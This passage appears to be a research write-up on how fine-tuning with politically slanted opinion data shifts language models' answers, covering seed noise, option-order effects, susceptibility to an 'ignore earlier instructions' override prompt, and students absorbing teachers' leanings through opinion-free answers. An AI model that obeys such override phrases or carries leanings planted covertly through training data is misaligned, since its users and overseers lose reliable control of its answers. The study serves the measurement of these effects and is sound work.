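| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 30% and 80% | 0.22 and 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 40% and 60% | 0.25 and 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.08 |

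The gaps are six to sixteen times the standard deviation across seeds. That standard deviation is an average over all 11 mixtures. It is probably too low for the middle of the range, because the extreme mixtures have scores near 0 or 1, which have little room to vary. If it were doubled, every gap would still exceed three standard deviations. With these questions and this prompt, the training data clearly caused the difference.

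The scores also exaggerate differences in the training data. A model trained on 60% Democratic answers gave about 72% Democratic answers, and one trained on 40% gave about 26%. A 20-point difference in training data can therefore produce a gap of about 46 points between two fine-tunes. Having the models reason before answering brought the scores much closer to the shares in the data.

The amount of exaggeration depends on the order of the training stages. When DPO came last, 60% Democratic data gave a score of 0.77, but when GRPO followed DPO, it took 80% to reach 0.74. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes the model so confident that its sampled answers are nearly all alike, which leaves GRPO few differences to reward or discourage. Two fine-tunes can have identical data in the final stage and still score differently because of earlier stages.

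Chance variation also depends on the training method. In the three model families, one run's standard deviation was 0.012 to 0.023 when DPO followed SFT, 0.023 to 0.042 after SFT alone, and 0.025 to 0.064 when GRPO followed SFT. The highest figure, 0.076, came from OLMo 2 after all three stages with DPO last. A laboratory that takes its estimate of seed variation from another study should at least choose one that used the same training method.

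Real post-training data contain far more than opinions, so the team also mixed the 2,500 opinion examples with up to 12,500 general knowledge questions. The scores still rose with the Democratic share, and the exaggeration shrank only slightly.

### Questions outside the training data

The results in the table are for questions whose paraphrases were in the training data. The questions the team set aside show whether a model has acquired a general leaning or only learned particular answers. For 15 pairs of Llama models, chosen to lean in opposite directions on party, education or religion, the average gap was 63 percentage points on the covered questions and 29 points, a little less than half as much, on the questions set aside.

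On these uncovered questions, the scores changed mainly between shares of 30% and 70%, and they no longer exaggerated the data. Between 8% and 19% of the models' answers matched neither group's majority, compared with mostly under 3% on the covered questions. The score leaves these answers out, so it is based on fewer questions for some siblings than for others. Counting them in the denominator lowered the scores but did not change the overall pattern.

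The team measured seed variation only on covered questions about party, so the variation on uncovered questions is unknown. The difference between sibling models is also smaller on uncovered questions, so a small gap there takes more training runs to confirm than a small gap on covered questions.

### Opinions or digits?

Comparing seeds shows that the training made a difference, but changing the prompt makes it less clear what that difference is. Liu and colleagues tested the same models with four new templates. Two of them reworded the instructions, for example by asking which statement is closer to the model's own view, and the distance between the most and least Democratic models then changed by at most 0.15.

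Replacing the digits with letters had a larger effect, reducing that distance (out of a possible 1) by 0.04 to 0.19 after SFT and by 0.31 to 0.60 on other training paths. When the team reversed the options but kept the digits in ascending order, more Democratic data usually made the models look less Democratic.

This would happen if a model had learned to answer a certain question with "3" instead of learning the opinion printed beside the 3, because reversing the list puts the opposite opinion there. The team concluded that the models had learned preferences for option labels, and another of their tests supports this. They gave some of the trained models WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a word in a sentence refers to, each with two numbered answers. The right answer is "1" in 51% of the puzzles, but the models answered "1" between 13% and 95% of the time, depending on the opinions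 in their training data. On a knowledge test with lettered options, their choices were much more alike.

The trained difference is thus many times larger than seed noise, but its sign depends on the order of the options. Asking every question in both orders and averaging the results would give a much smaller gap, which would be a better estimate of the difference in opinion. The training always used digits in a fixed order, so ordinary fine-tunes, which learn from varied text, may not show such an extreme effect. But even without this training, the instruct versions of the three models were sensitive to order. Their choices with the options reversed differed from their choices under another template on 47% to 51% of questions, compared with 28% to 45% for the other templates.

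### Equal scores after different training

Two siblings with the same score may also differ in how easily an instruction changes their answers. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that were neutral on party after two stages of training, with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. They then added an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and choose the answer of the party the model sided with slightly less. Models that had also been neutral after the first stage switched 58% of the relevant answers, compared with 7% for models that had first leaned Republican and 5% for those that had first leaned Democratic. Only three models were neutral after both stages, and their rates ranged from 26% to 83%, but three-stage training gave the same pattern.

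A model's training history therefore affects how much a prompt moves its score. This model-by-prompt interaction makes fine-tunes of one base model hard to compare. These models score similarly under the original prompt but would score differently under a more insistent one, even though their weights had not changed.

### Training on a sibling's answers

The weakest intervention in the study used training data that contained no opinions. Liu and colleagues had pairs of trained "teacher" models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 knowledge questions, maths problems or word puzzles, then fine-tuned small base models, the "students", on those answers. The two students in each pair came from the same base and learned from the same questions, and only their teachers' answers differed.

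The students still picked up some of the teachers' leanings. On average, the students of opposite teachers differed by 3.6 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.5 for Qwen3 1.7B and 5.6 for OLMo 2 1B, compared with 63 for the teachers. The average gap was positive for every type of training, group of people and kind of task. The students' opinion questions had numbered options, so an inherited tendency to pick certain digits may explain part of the gap. But the gap also appeared in students whose teachers had answered with letters or worked solutions.

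Seeds matter much more at this size. The team did not repeat the students' training. If one student's score had a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, which is typical of the larger models, the gap between two students would have a standard deviation of 5.7 points. Any single pair could then easily show no difference, or one in the wrong direction. Each average covers 45 pairs, which reduces the standard error to about 0.8 points if the pairs are independent. On that estimate, the Llama and OLMo gaps are clearly larger than the noise and the Qwen gap is borderline.
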